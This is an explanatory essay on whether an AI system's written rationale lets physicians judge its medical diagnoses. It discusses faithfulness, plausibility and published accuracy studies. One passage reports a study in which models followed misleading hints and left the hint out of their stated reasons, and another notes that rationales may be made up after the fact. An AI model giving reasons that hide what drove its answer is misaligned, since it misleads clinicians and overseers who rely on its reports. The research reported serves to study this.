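# Judging whether to trust an AI system in high-stakes decisions from the rationale it gives

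## What is a stated rationale, and what is it used to judge?

A stated rationale, or simply a rationale, is the set of reasons an AI system gives for its answer, in words a person can read. AI systems that advise on diagnoses and other high-stakes decisions now routinely give one. Some researchers think a physician who cannot see how a system works can still judge whether to trust it by reading its rationale.

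*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) uses questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. In one, an 80-year-old woman breaks her hip in a fall and surgeons fit a prosthesis. Shortly afterwards, she suddenly struggles to breathe. She is drowsy and knows who she is, but not where she is or what the date is. Her temperature is 38.6 °C, her pulse is 135, her blood oxygen is 81%, and she has petechiae, pinpoint spots of bleeding under the skin, on her chest. The most likely diagnosis is fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow enters the blood and blocks small vessels in the lungs and brain. One version of the rationale gives four reasons for this diagnosis: the petechiae, the altered mental state, the shortness of breath and the recent surgery.

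The researchers wrote that rationale themselves, as a worked example for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to imitate on about 500 further questions. If a model had produced it, a physician on the ward would have a diagnosis and four reasons for it, and would have to decide what to do.

### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how words tend to follow one another. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. This process produces both the diagnosis and the reasons. No separate part of the program monitors the computation and reports on it, which is one reason Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a model's explanations of itself amount to introspection.

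A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Some models write one when the prompt asks for it, while developers train others to write one by default, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes. Savage and colleagues prompted for one by telling the model to reason step by step and showing it two worked examples.

The steps a model writes out can help it reach the right answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Each token comes from one pass through a network of fixed depth, so a model that has to answer at once can do only a limited amount of sequential computation, however hard the question. If it can write first, it can record an intermediate result, read it back, and continue from there for as many steps as the problem needs. In the exam experiment, GPT-3.5, an older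 model, got 31% of questions right without a chain of thought and 46% with one, but the prompt that did better also contained the worked examples, so the steps may not account for the whole improvement.

A chain of thought can therefore be part of what caused the answer, while a paragraph written after the answer can only describe the causes, correctly or incorrectly.

What the physician actually reads may be something else again. Underneath all the text is the computation itself, a great mass of numbers. Then there is the raw chain of thought, possibly a summary of it, and the explanation inside the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, treat the raw trace, the summary and the explanation written after the answer as different things for a user to meet, and access to them varies a good deal:

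- DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, outputs its reasoning text before its answer, and *Medical reasoning in LLMs* takes advantage of this to compare that reasoning with the reasoning of medical experts.
- OpenAI does both. In OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* the company has the raw text returned for its downloadable models but not for the models it hosts. For the hosted ones, OpenAI supplies a summary if the developer asks.
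- According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for the Claude models, users never receive the raw chain of thought. They can get a summary, which a different model writes, and on newer models even that is off by default. Anthropic had earlier chosen to make the thought process of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible.
- Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts".

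These texts can differ on what mattered. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, put misleading hints into multiple-choice questions and collected 10,506 cases in which one of 12 downloadable models followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words related to the hint and the final answer contained none. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Young used a crude keyword search, and the 55.4% is an average; the rate ranged from about 20% to 95% across models. On the ward, the equivalent would be a chain of thought that mentions a colleague's note already suggesting fat embolism, followed by an answer that leaves the note out of the four reasons it gives.

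### Accepting an answer and approving a model

Savage and colleagues hope that a rationale will let physicians evaluate whether a response is "likely correct", and that it will bring language models closer to safe use in medicine. Judging whether one response is likely correct is a separate decision from judging whether a model is safe to use.

The physician has to decide whether to accept this answer for this patient, and she can examine the patient again, order a scan or call a colleague. The hospital has to decide whether the model should be advising anyone. That decision depends on the model's fitness for use, meaning whether it performs well and safely enough for a stated task, setting and group of people, including future patients.

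The qualification "for a stated task" matters a lot. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 found the right diagnosis for 76% of the exam questions and 38% of the difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nobody could have inferred either figure from the rationale for the woman with the broken hip, because a weak model gets some patients right and may give excellent reasons for them, and a strong model gets some wrong. But a physician who knows that a model fails on most cases of the kind in front of her has good reason to be more suspicious of its next rationale.

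The physician also has to guard against automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence. An example would be if a scan showed a large blood clot in the patient's lung and she kept treating fat embolism because the system had recommended it. Seeing four good reasons on the screen might make this more likely, or it might give her something specific to compare with the scan. Only trials with physicians can show which effect the reasons have.

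### A rationale as an argument and as a report

There are two quite different things a reader can be doing with those four reasons.

The physician can read the reasons as an argument, in which case it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. Someone can check whether the woman has petechiae by looking. Textbooks cover whether hip surgery can release fat from the marrow and whether that fat can cause confusion by blocking small vessels in the brain. The physician can also consider whether the reasons favour fat embolism over the alternatives, and she might notice that the four are not equally useful. Breathlessness and recent surgery fit a blood clot in the lung just as well, and in another of their worked examples Savage and colleagues pick out the petechiae as the finding that favours fat embolism. Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning "valid" when its steps are correct by the rules of the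 field and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. In medicine the facts have to be right too, and "sound" is a convenient word for a rationale that is both valid and factually correct.

Or she can read them as a report that the model gave this diagnosis because of these four findings. That is a claim about the model, so examining the patient can't confirm it. Read this way, the rationale is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what led the model to its answer.

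In the opening case, the rationale could be a sound argument for the diagnosis and still be a false report of how the model reached it. Exam questions circulate widely, and the model may have seen this one in training with the answer attached. If it reproduced "fat embolism" from memory and produced four reasons to match, the physician could still act on the argument once she had checked it. But a hospital that took the rationale as evidence that the model weighs petechiae properly would be wrong about how the model will handle a patient whose case has never appeared in an exam.

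Now suppose the model relies on a crude rule, that sudden breathlessness after a bone operation means fat embolism, and gives that rule as its rationale. The rationale faithfully reports how the model reached its diagnosis, but it is a bad argument because the rule gives no reason to prefer fat embolism to a clot. The diagnosis is right for this woman only by luck. The rationale is still very useful to the hospital, because it shows that the model will misdiagnose the next patient if her breathlessness comes from a clot.

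Reading a rationale as an argument mostly helps someone decide whether to accept the answer, while reading it as a report of the model's reasoning mostly helps them decide whether to trust the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate critically, and not as accounts of its reasoning. They also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. It is hard to hold both positions without qualification, because if a physician has confirmed every step herself, how the model actually reached the diagnosis seems irrelevant to her patient. The best argument for their caution is probably that a rationale may give four true reasons and omit a fact that counts against the diagnosis, and a reader who checks only the stated reasons will not find it.

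### Plausible, faithful, checkable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, whether or not it is true, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right.

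Language models easily produce plausible text. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, point out that models learn from human writing, and that developers then train them further on the ratings of human evaluators, who reward whatever seems coherent. People can write plausible mistakes as well. Another worked example from Savage and colleagues concerns a man with chest pain some weeks after a heart attack. It adjusts the probabilities finding by finding, arrives at a 55% probability of *myocardial infarction* (a heart attack), and then concludes that he has *Dressler syndrome*, an inflammation around the heart. The researchers presumably meant Dressler syndrome both times, but the mistake is easy to miss.

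Faithfulness is harder to assess. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) models it for chains of thought, with P as the question, C as the written steps and A as the answer. In faithful reasoning the question influences the answer through the steps, P → C → A, whereas unfaithful reasoning has a direct route, P → A, that bypasses them. The steps carry everything relevant when the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that once you know the steps, knowing the question tells you almost nothing more about the answer. Writing the steps before the answer does not guarantee this, and Savage and colleagues concede that GPT-4 may have been explaining its diagnoses after the fact in the format they had asked for.

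Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy and whose explanation names white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, when the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the patient's last appointment. A reader could not tell this from the text. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by changing a step in the explanation and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different tests can support different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose.

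A rationale is checkable if a given reader can test its claims and steps against something other than the model's word. A physician at the bedside can look for petechiae, but a reviewer with only the typed history has to take them on trust. Checkability also depends on the form of the rationale. In the probabilistic version of the fat embolism example, the petechiae raise the probability of the diagnosis from 0.05% to 5%. By Bayes' rule, that increase is correct only if petechiae are about 105 times as common in patients with fat embolism as in comparable patients without it. That may be true, but the rationale gives no source for the figure, and most readers would not think to work it out. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks, such as verifying arithmetic or a formal proof, to judging plausibility, but a diagnosis seldom allows many of these checks.

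Written rationales argue for an answer, unlike the explanations that researchers used to build for AI systems. Those were mostly heat maps, which colour the parts of an image or text that mattered to the output, or lists of features with a weight for each. A separate procedure usually computes them. For example, the well-known procedure LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case and uses that model's weights. Such maps are not automatically faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a heat map as a claim about which inputs mattered, which researchers can test by erasing those inputs. They also show that a map can be useful without being faithful, by imagining a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system but learn nothing true about how it works. A heat map of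 the woman's notes might highlight "petechiae" and "femoral neck fracture", but the physician would have to work out for herself why they point to fat embolism. A written rationale supplies the connecting claims, so she can dispute them.

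## Why might a rationale let experts decide whether to trust a model?

A common worry about language models in medicine is that they seem to reach diagnoses by an opaque method unrelated to how clinicians think. To address this, Savage and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write in the styles of reasoning that clinicians use, such as differential diagnosis (narrowing down a list of possible diagnoses) and Bayesian inference. GPT-4 imitated these styles with no significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that a physician can judge an answer by checking whether the rationale's facts are right and its logic holds.

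This claim is more modest than it might appear. They think GPT-4 can imitate clinical reasoning but can't apply it as a human would, and they warn that even a rationale with no errors does not guarantee a correct answer. They think the imitation is still useful because it puts the answer in a form that physicians know how to criticise.

### What has to be true

For the argument to work on a single answer, three things have to be true:

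1. Wrong answers usually come with a mistake in the rationale, and right answers usually don't.
2. The physician can see the mistake.
3. She acts on what she sees, by rejecting the answer or at least investigating further.

To get from there to trusting the model in general, you need two more:

4. The rationale is faithful.
5. The cases people have read resemble the cases the model will meet later.

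Even if each premise about a single answer usually holds, the physician may miss many wrong answers. Suppose 80% of wrong answers come with a mistake in the rationale, physicians notice 80% of those mistakes, and they act on 80% of the ones they notice. They will catch only about half of the wrong answers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). These figures are invented, but Savage and colleagues found false logic far more often in rationales for wrong answers than for right ones. Right answers must also come with rationales without mistakes, or the physician will reject good advice.

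The physician can check the rationale as an argument, so she doesn't need it to be faithful. The hospital needs faithful rationales, similar cases, and readers who can recognise bad reasons and act on them. But it doesn't have to assume that wrong answers come with bad rationales, because a faithful rationale would reveal the crude rule about breathlessness even in a patient for whom the rule happened to give the right answer.

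A hospital could also compare a few hundred of the model's answers with the true diagnoses and approve the model because it was usually right. That would be sensible, but it wouldn't require reading the rationales.

Savage and colleagues argue mainly about using rationales to judge a single answer. They also claim that such rationales bring models closer to safe use in medicine, but that claim depends on the premises about the model as well. They suggest that GPT-4 may have explained its diagnoses after the fact, which counts against one of those premises.

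### Why the argument is attractive

Doctors already use each other's reasoning to decide whether to trust advice. In 1983, William Swartout observed that a physician who consults an expert may ask whether the expert considered some factor, or how much a particular finding mattered, and expects the expert to justify the answer by sound medical principles. Swartout thought a computer program acting as a consultant should be able to answer such questions with the same kind of justification.

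A rationale can help a physician decide whether to trust a prediction by showing where her judgment differs from the system's. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe a system whose explanation shows that it treats some lab results as harmless when the clinician finds them worrying. She can then decide not to trust its prediction for this patient. If she saw only the prediction, she would know that she disagreed with it but not which results were behind the disagreement. They compare this with what physicians do whenever tests conflict, for instance when a CT scan appears to show an infected mass but blood tests show no sign of infection.

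Practitioners are also legally responsible for a wrong decision, even when an AI model contributed to it. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on AI in healthcare, therefore calls their wish for some transparency "perfectly understandable". *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* adds that physicians need to exchange information with patients making an informed choice, and recommends letting physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

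Justifying a decision and explaining the software's output are slightly different needs. A physician answering to a coroner needs an argument that she has checked and is willing to give as her own, not just "the computer recommended it", and an unfaithful rationale can supply that argument. But a patient who asks why the software flagged her as high-risk wants to know what the software did, and she can learn that only from a faithful rationale.

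### Medicine already relies on things nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demanding explanations gets medicine's priorities wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works remains uncertain. In both cases, good evidence that the treatment worked was enough.

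London also points out that plausible explanations have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because those people were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group. London concludes that trust should depend on accuracy, tested on the specific task. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring benefits that make up for any lost accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge.

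That criticism hardly applies to written rationales. London worried that hospitals would give up an accurate opaque system for a simpler and worse one, but a language model can often write out its steps without losing accuracy.

The history of mastectomy shows a more serious problem. If a system in the 1950s had recommended the radical operation and given the standard reason, an expert surgeon would have read the rationale carefully and approved of it, because the surgeon believed the same mistaken theory. A physician can catch a model's departures from current medical knowledge, but she will usually miss errors in that knowledge. This suggests that she should give more weight to the parts of a rationale that she can check against the patient or trial results, and less to an elegant explanation of mechanisms.

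Cinà and colleagues respond to McCoy and colleagues' comparison with drugs by noting that medicine does demand understanding of some tools. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for example, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. They also see no need to choose between testing a model and explaining it. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice, so it would help if developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins.

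One of London's own examples seems to support them. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which was more accurate than the alternatives, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals typically send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowers their risk. London thinks the prediction is correct for patients who get standard care, and that hospitals should simply not use it to decide who needs intensive care. That seems right, but someone has to notice the pattern before anyone can say which decisions the model is safe for, and people notice such patterns more easily when they can see a model's reasons.

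Suppose a trial shows that a model is right for 90% of patients like the woman with the broken hip. That is an excellent reason to use the model, but it doesn't help the physician work out whether this woman is one of the other 10%. Reading the rationale might help, if wrong answers tend to come with worse rationales.

### False reassurance about a single case

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations are bad at helping experts decide whether to trust a model. According to Cinà and colleagues, they think explanations can help people study how a system behaves in general, but someone looking at a single case often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on unjustified intuition. For example, if a heat map highlights the part of a scan that contains a kidney, the physician assumes that the system recognised the kidney, when it may have responded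 to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on validation, which means testing the system's performance.

Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call what people get from explanations made up after the fact "ersatz understanding". *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that an explanation may confirm a physician's mistaken belief, or may clash with her clinical knowledge and lead her to dismiss a good model. *To explain or not to explain?* mentions experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

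Cinà and colleagues answer that the kidney problem mostly affects images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while an entry in a health record has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense. They would address human bias by training users, and they point out that researchers constantly misunderstand *p*-values (a standard statistical measure), yet nobody considers this a good reason to abandon significance testing.

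The reply works well for a written rationale if the physician reads the rationale as an argument, but not if she reads it as a report of what the model used. When she sees the word "petechiae", she will naturally assume that the model gave weight to the petechiae, just as she assumed that the imaging system had recognised a kidney. The word is no better evidence of what the model used than the highlighted patch was. Training might teach her to resist the assumption, but she still would not know what the model had used.

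### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues instead that people should stop explaining opaque models and use ones they can read directly. Her best-known example of an opaque model is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Rudin reports that three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict rearrest equally well.

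Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the model computed, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So every explanation departs from the model somewhere, and the reader doesn't know where. An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model works. For example, a model might predict arrests using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" might fit the model's predictions fairly well even though the model never uses race.

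Rudin is writing about explanations that come from a second model built to imitate the first. A rationale that a physician reads as an argument for a diagnosis isn't an imitation, so it doesn't have to match the model's computation. Rudin's objection does apply if the physician reads the rationale as a report of that computation, since four sentences can't reproduce what a huge network did. An incomplete report may still be accurate enough to be useful, but Rudin is right that the reader often can't tell whether it is.

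Another of Rudin's points is harder to answer. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were a short list of rules, they could see that seriousness was missing and adjust for it themselves. A rationale doesn't reliably show which factors a model left out. If none of a model's four reasons mentions a patient's kidney function, the physician can't tell whether the model ignored it or used it without saying so.

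Hospitals should probably follow Rudin's advice when the question is narrow and the data come in a table. Rudin maintains that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, which improved performance much more. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that is as accurate as the best opaque ones. Buying a language model for that job and then studying its rationales would be needlessly difficult.

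But the woman with the broken hip comes with several paragraphs of notes, and her diagnosis could be almost anything. A three-line list of rules can't process the notes. In 2018, Rudin wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that required a completely opaque model. Open-ended diagnosis from free text now looks like a reasonable candidate.

### Do colleagues know their own reasons?

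The comparison with colleagues assumes that a doctor who explains a diagnosis can tell you how she reached it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected a lot of evidence that people are bad at explaining how they reached their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

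Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for their reasons work out a plausible cause, without looking inward at all. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supports this. Women read a job applicant's file, in which the researchers had varied details such as her looks and her academic record, then rated her and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such details would affect them. The reports and the guesses were very similar. On the applicant's intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, both were very accurate, with the reports having a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects and the guesses 0.98. On how much the women liked her, the reports tended to run opposite to the true effects, with a correlation of −0.31.

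Clinicians do somewhat better at explaining their own judgments. When clinical psychologists stated how much weight they gave to different test scores, their answers were at least somewhat related to the weights that researchers inferred from their diagnoses. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since the psychologists had learned explicit rules and could probably have stated the weights before seeing any patients. If so, a colleague's reasons are a better guide to what the textbook recommends than to what influenced her decision. The same could be true of a language model that learned from the same textbooks.

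More recent evidence suggests that people can report fairly accurately what drove their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, and then say how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation between what people said and what their choices revealed was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when the choices were between films. People also did better than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't merely guessing as an outsider would. But these choices were matters of taste, and the relevant features were set out for everyone. A physician who unconsciously favours the first diagnosis in the referral letter is more like the people choosing stockings.

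The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study doesn't test introspection properly, because it asks people about the psychological causes of their decision process and not about the process itself. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much here, because someone relying on a colleague's judgement would want to know about a hidden cause, like the order of the findings in the notes.

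So doctors trust their colleagues even though the reasons colleagues give are patchy accounts of their thinking. London takes this as a reason not to demand more from machines. But doctors have other grounds for trusting a colleague. They know she has trained for years, they may have seen how her patients fared, and they can expect her to answer for her mistakes. A colleague's fluent explanation of fat embolism is also some evidence of competence, because learning to give one takes a long time. A language model writes fluent medical prose whether or not it has the diagnosis right, so a physician who gives its fluency as much weight as a colleague's will trust it too much.

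Nisbett and Wilson would count a person's report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general situation. By the same standard, a hospital learns something about a model from its rationale only if the rationale lets the hospital predict the model's behavior more accurately than a physician could from the case and the diagnosis alone.

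### Can anyone test for faithfulness?

Applying a standard like that requires tests, and Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the existing ones suit language models. Many of these tests delete the words that an explanation cites. If the model still diagnoses fat embolism after the petechiae are deleted from the notes, the petechiae supposedly weren't the reason for its diagnosis.

Tests that edit a model's input to see whether its answer changes can mislead in several ways. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a changed answer may not be due to the edit. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer. The tests assume that each part of the input contributes separately, but a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, models sometimes still label the sentiment of a review after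 researchers have removed every word that expressed any. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, which makes it hard to study the decision separately from the explanation.

None of this shows that rationales are unfaithful, and some of the problems have fairly obvious remedies. A hospital could delete the petechiae from the case and run it 100 times, then delete something irrelevant instead, like the colour of the patient's dressing gown, and run it 100 times more. If the diagnosis changed in 60 runs without the petechiae and in 5 without the dressing gown, it would be reasonable to believe that the petechiae affect the model's diagnosis. If the diagnosis usually stayed the same without the petechiae, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored them or might have used them along with three other findings that were enough without them.

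## How much does a sound rationale reveal about the answer?

Judging an answer by its rationale works only if the rationales for wrong answers usually contain mistakes the reader can see and those for right answers usually don't. Savage and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how often this happens. They used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so their exact numbers probably don't apply to any system a hospital would buy today.

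### Two physicians read 100 rationales

The researchers took 518 diagnostic questions from the exam and removed the multiple-choice options, so that the model had to come up with the diagnosis itself. They tried an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and four prompts that asked for a particular style of clinical reasoning:

| Prompt | What the model has to do | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
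| Ordinary | Reason step by step | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | Match symptoms, signs and lab results to diseases | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | Work out the underlying physiology | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | List possible diagnoses, then narrow them down | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | Start from a probability and update it with each finding | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 did significantly worse when it had to narrow down a list of possible diagnoses or reason from physiology, but GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 was right on 34% of about 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the differential-diagnosis prompt.

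Two of the physicians on the team then read the first 100 rationales GPT-4 had written for the differential-diagnosis prompt, looking for factual mistakes and false logic. They didn't see the question or the correct diagnosis, or know whether GPT-4 had got it right. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

Savage and colleagues also published examples of wrong answers with the mistakes marked. In one, a 15-year-old girl has a severe headache, fever and confusion after a camping trip where she swam in a lake. GPT-4's rationale sensibly attributed her symptoms to a virus inflaming her brain, but its answer was *Naegleria fowleri*, an amoeba. The correct answer was herpes simplex virus. A reader who remembers some microbiology can catch this mistake without seeing the patient.

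Other mistakes can't be detected without the patient's notes. A man with liver disease had almost stopped producing urine, and GPT-4 attributed this to damage to the kidney itself, partly on the grounds that the sodium in his urine was too high for liver disease to be the cause. His urine sodium was actually low, and liver disease was causing the kidney failure. The rationale didn't give the sodium figure, so a reader would need his lab results to notice the mistake.

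A physician at the bedside might therefore catch more than 65% of wrong answers. But these two readers were looking for mistakes and had no patients waiting, so a busy physician might catch fewer. The sample was also small. If GPT-4 did as well on these 100 questions as on the rest, only about 22 of its answers were wrong, and the 95% confidence interval around the 65% runs from roughly 45% to 80%.

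The researchers warn that they tested only two models, in English, on American questions, and that they can't generalise their findings to other models. They also expect language models to keep producing faulty reasoning unpredictably.

### The check as a diagnostic test

Reading a rationale works like a diagnostic test for wrong answers. The test is positive when the reader finds a mistake in the rationale, which happens for 65% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones. How likely an answer is to be wrong after either result also depends on how often the model is wrong overall.

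Call a rationale "flagged" if the reader finds a mistake in it and "clean" if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | clean) = P(clean | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(clean | right) × P(right) + P(clean | wrong) × P(wrong)]

For the exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy of 78% gives (0.82 × 0.78) ÷ (0.82 × 0.78 + 0.35 × 0.22), or about 0.89. The same calculation for 1,000 answers at three levels of accuracy looks like this:

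| Model's accuracy | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Flagged, right | Flagged, wrong | Chance a clean answer is right | Chance a flagged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% (exam questions) | 640 | 77 | 140 | 143 | 89% | 50% |
| 34% (hard published cases) | 279 | 231 | 61 | 429 | 55% | 88% |
| 97% (hypothetical) | 795 | 10 | 175 | 20 | 99% | 10% |

On the exam questions, the check is useful but not decisive. A clean rationale raises the chance that the answer is right from 78% to 89%, and a flagged one lowers it to about 50%.

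The second row is more worrying, because physicians are most likely to want advice on hard cases. In these cases, an answer with a clean rationale is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A flag is much more informative, since seven out of eight flagged answers are wrong.

The third row is closer to the accuracy of current models, at least on exams. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, put current models above 90% on questions in the style of the American licensing exam. At 97% accuracy, about nine flags in ten are false alarms. A physician who rejected every flagged answer would discard 175 right answers along with 20 wrong ones. If she instead responded to each flag by ordering another test or asking a colleague, she would double-check about a fifth of the answers and catch about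 two-thirds of the model's mistakes. That might be well worthwhile, depending on what the test costs and how bad the mistakes are.

All three rows assume that readers catch 65% of wrong answers and flag 18% of right ones for every case and model. Savage and colleagues measured those rates only on exam questions answered by GPT-4. Readers probably know less about hard cases and miss more wrong answers. A model that is right 97% of the time presumably no longer makes obvious errors such as confusing amoebae with viruses, so its remaining mistakes may be much harder to see. It may also make fewer slips when it is right, which would reduce false alarms, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 18% to about 2% for even half of the flagged answers to be wrong.

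Even for GPT-4, the 18% is doubtful. If 18% of the rationales for right answers contained at least one false statement, the average would be at least 0.18 false statements per rationale, but the paper reports 0.11. If that average is correct, at most 11% of right answers had a flawed rationale. On the exam questions, an answer with a flawed rationale would then be wrong at least 63% of the time, while the figure for clean rationales would hardly change.

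### Right answers with bad reasons

Other studies have often found higher rates of bad reasons behind right answers than Savage and colleagues did. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested an image-reading version of GPT-4 on 207 multiple-choice questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted the model to describe the image, then recall relevant medical knowledge, then reason its way to an answer, so that graders could see which step contained a mistake. Nine physicians graded the responses to questions in their own specialties.

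The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time. The physicians managed 77.8% without looking anything up and 95.2% when they could. But 35.5% of the model's right choices came with a flawed rationale:

- 27.2% had a flaw in the description of the image.
- 12.4% had a flaw in the reasoning.
- 8.9% had a flaw in the medical knowledge.

Some rationales had more than one kind of flaw, so these add up to more than 35.5%.

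In one case, the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it reached the right answer but gave no sound reason to exclude a condition that affects the pupils similarly.

These physicians may have found so many flaws partly because they had the official answer and explanation in front of them, unlike the two who read GPT-4's rationales blind. Physicians also sometimes disagreed about what counted as a flaw. When additional physicians graded the 34 general internal medicine questions, agreement was moderate on the image descriptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and better on the reasoning (0.70). Physicians who had answered more of their specialty's questions correctly also tended to find more flaws. This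 suggests that some of the others missed flaws, although it's hard to be sure with nine specialties and different questions in each.

Even if every wrong answer from the model came with a flawed rationale, which is the best possible case for checking rationales, about 61% of the flawed rationales would still belong to right answers, because the model gave so many more right answers than wrong ones. A physician who found every flaw but treated all flaws alike would do no better than that.

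Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, found something similar in four open models small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. They had each model answer questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to get a specialist training post, and give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting every option. A fifth model compared these reasons with commentaries that physicians had published on the same questions. In 13% to 38% of right answers, depending on the model, the model rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason, and its confidence did not indicate when this had happened.

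That range isn't directly comparable with the 18%, because a model that has to justify rejecting each wrong option has more chances to make a mistake. But a physician may need those extra reasons, since a bad reason for ruling out a blood clot could harm the next patient.

The most extreme figure comes from a study of rheumatoid arthritis that the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes. The model's diagnoses were 95% accurate, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces. If both figures cover the same cases, at least 66% of the correct diagnoses followed faulty reasoning, and at most 7% of the traces with a faulty step led to a wrong diagnosis. For that model, a physician who found a mistake in the reasoning would learn almost nothing about whether the diagnosis was correct.

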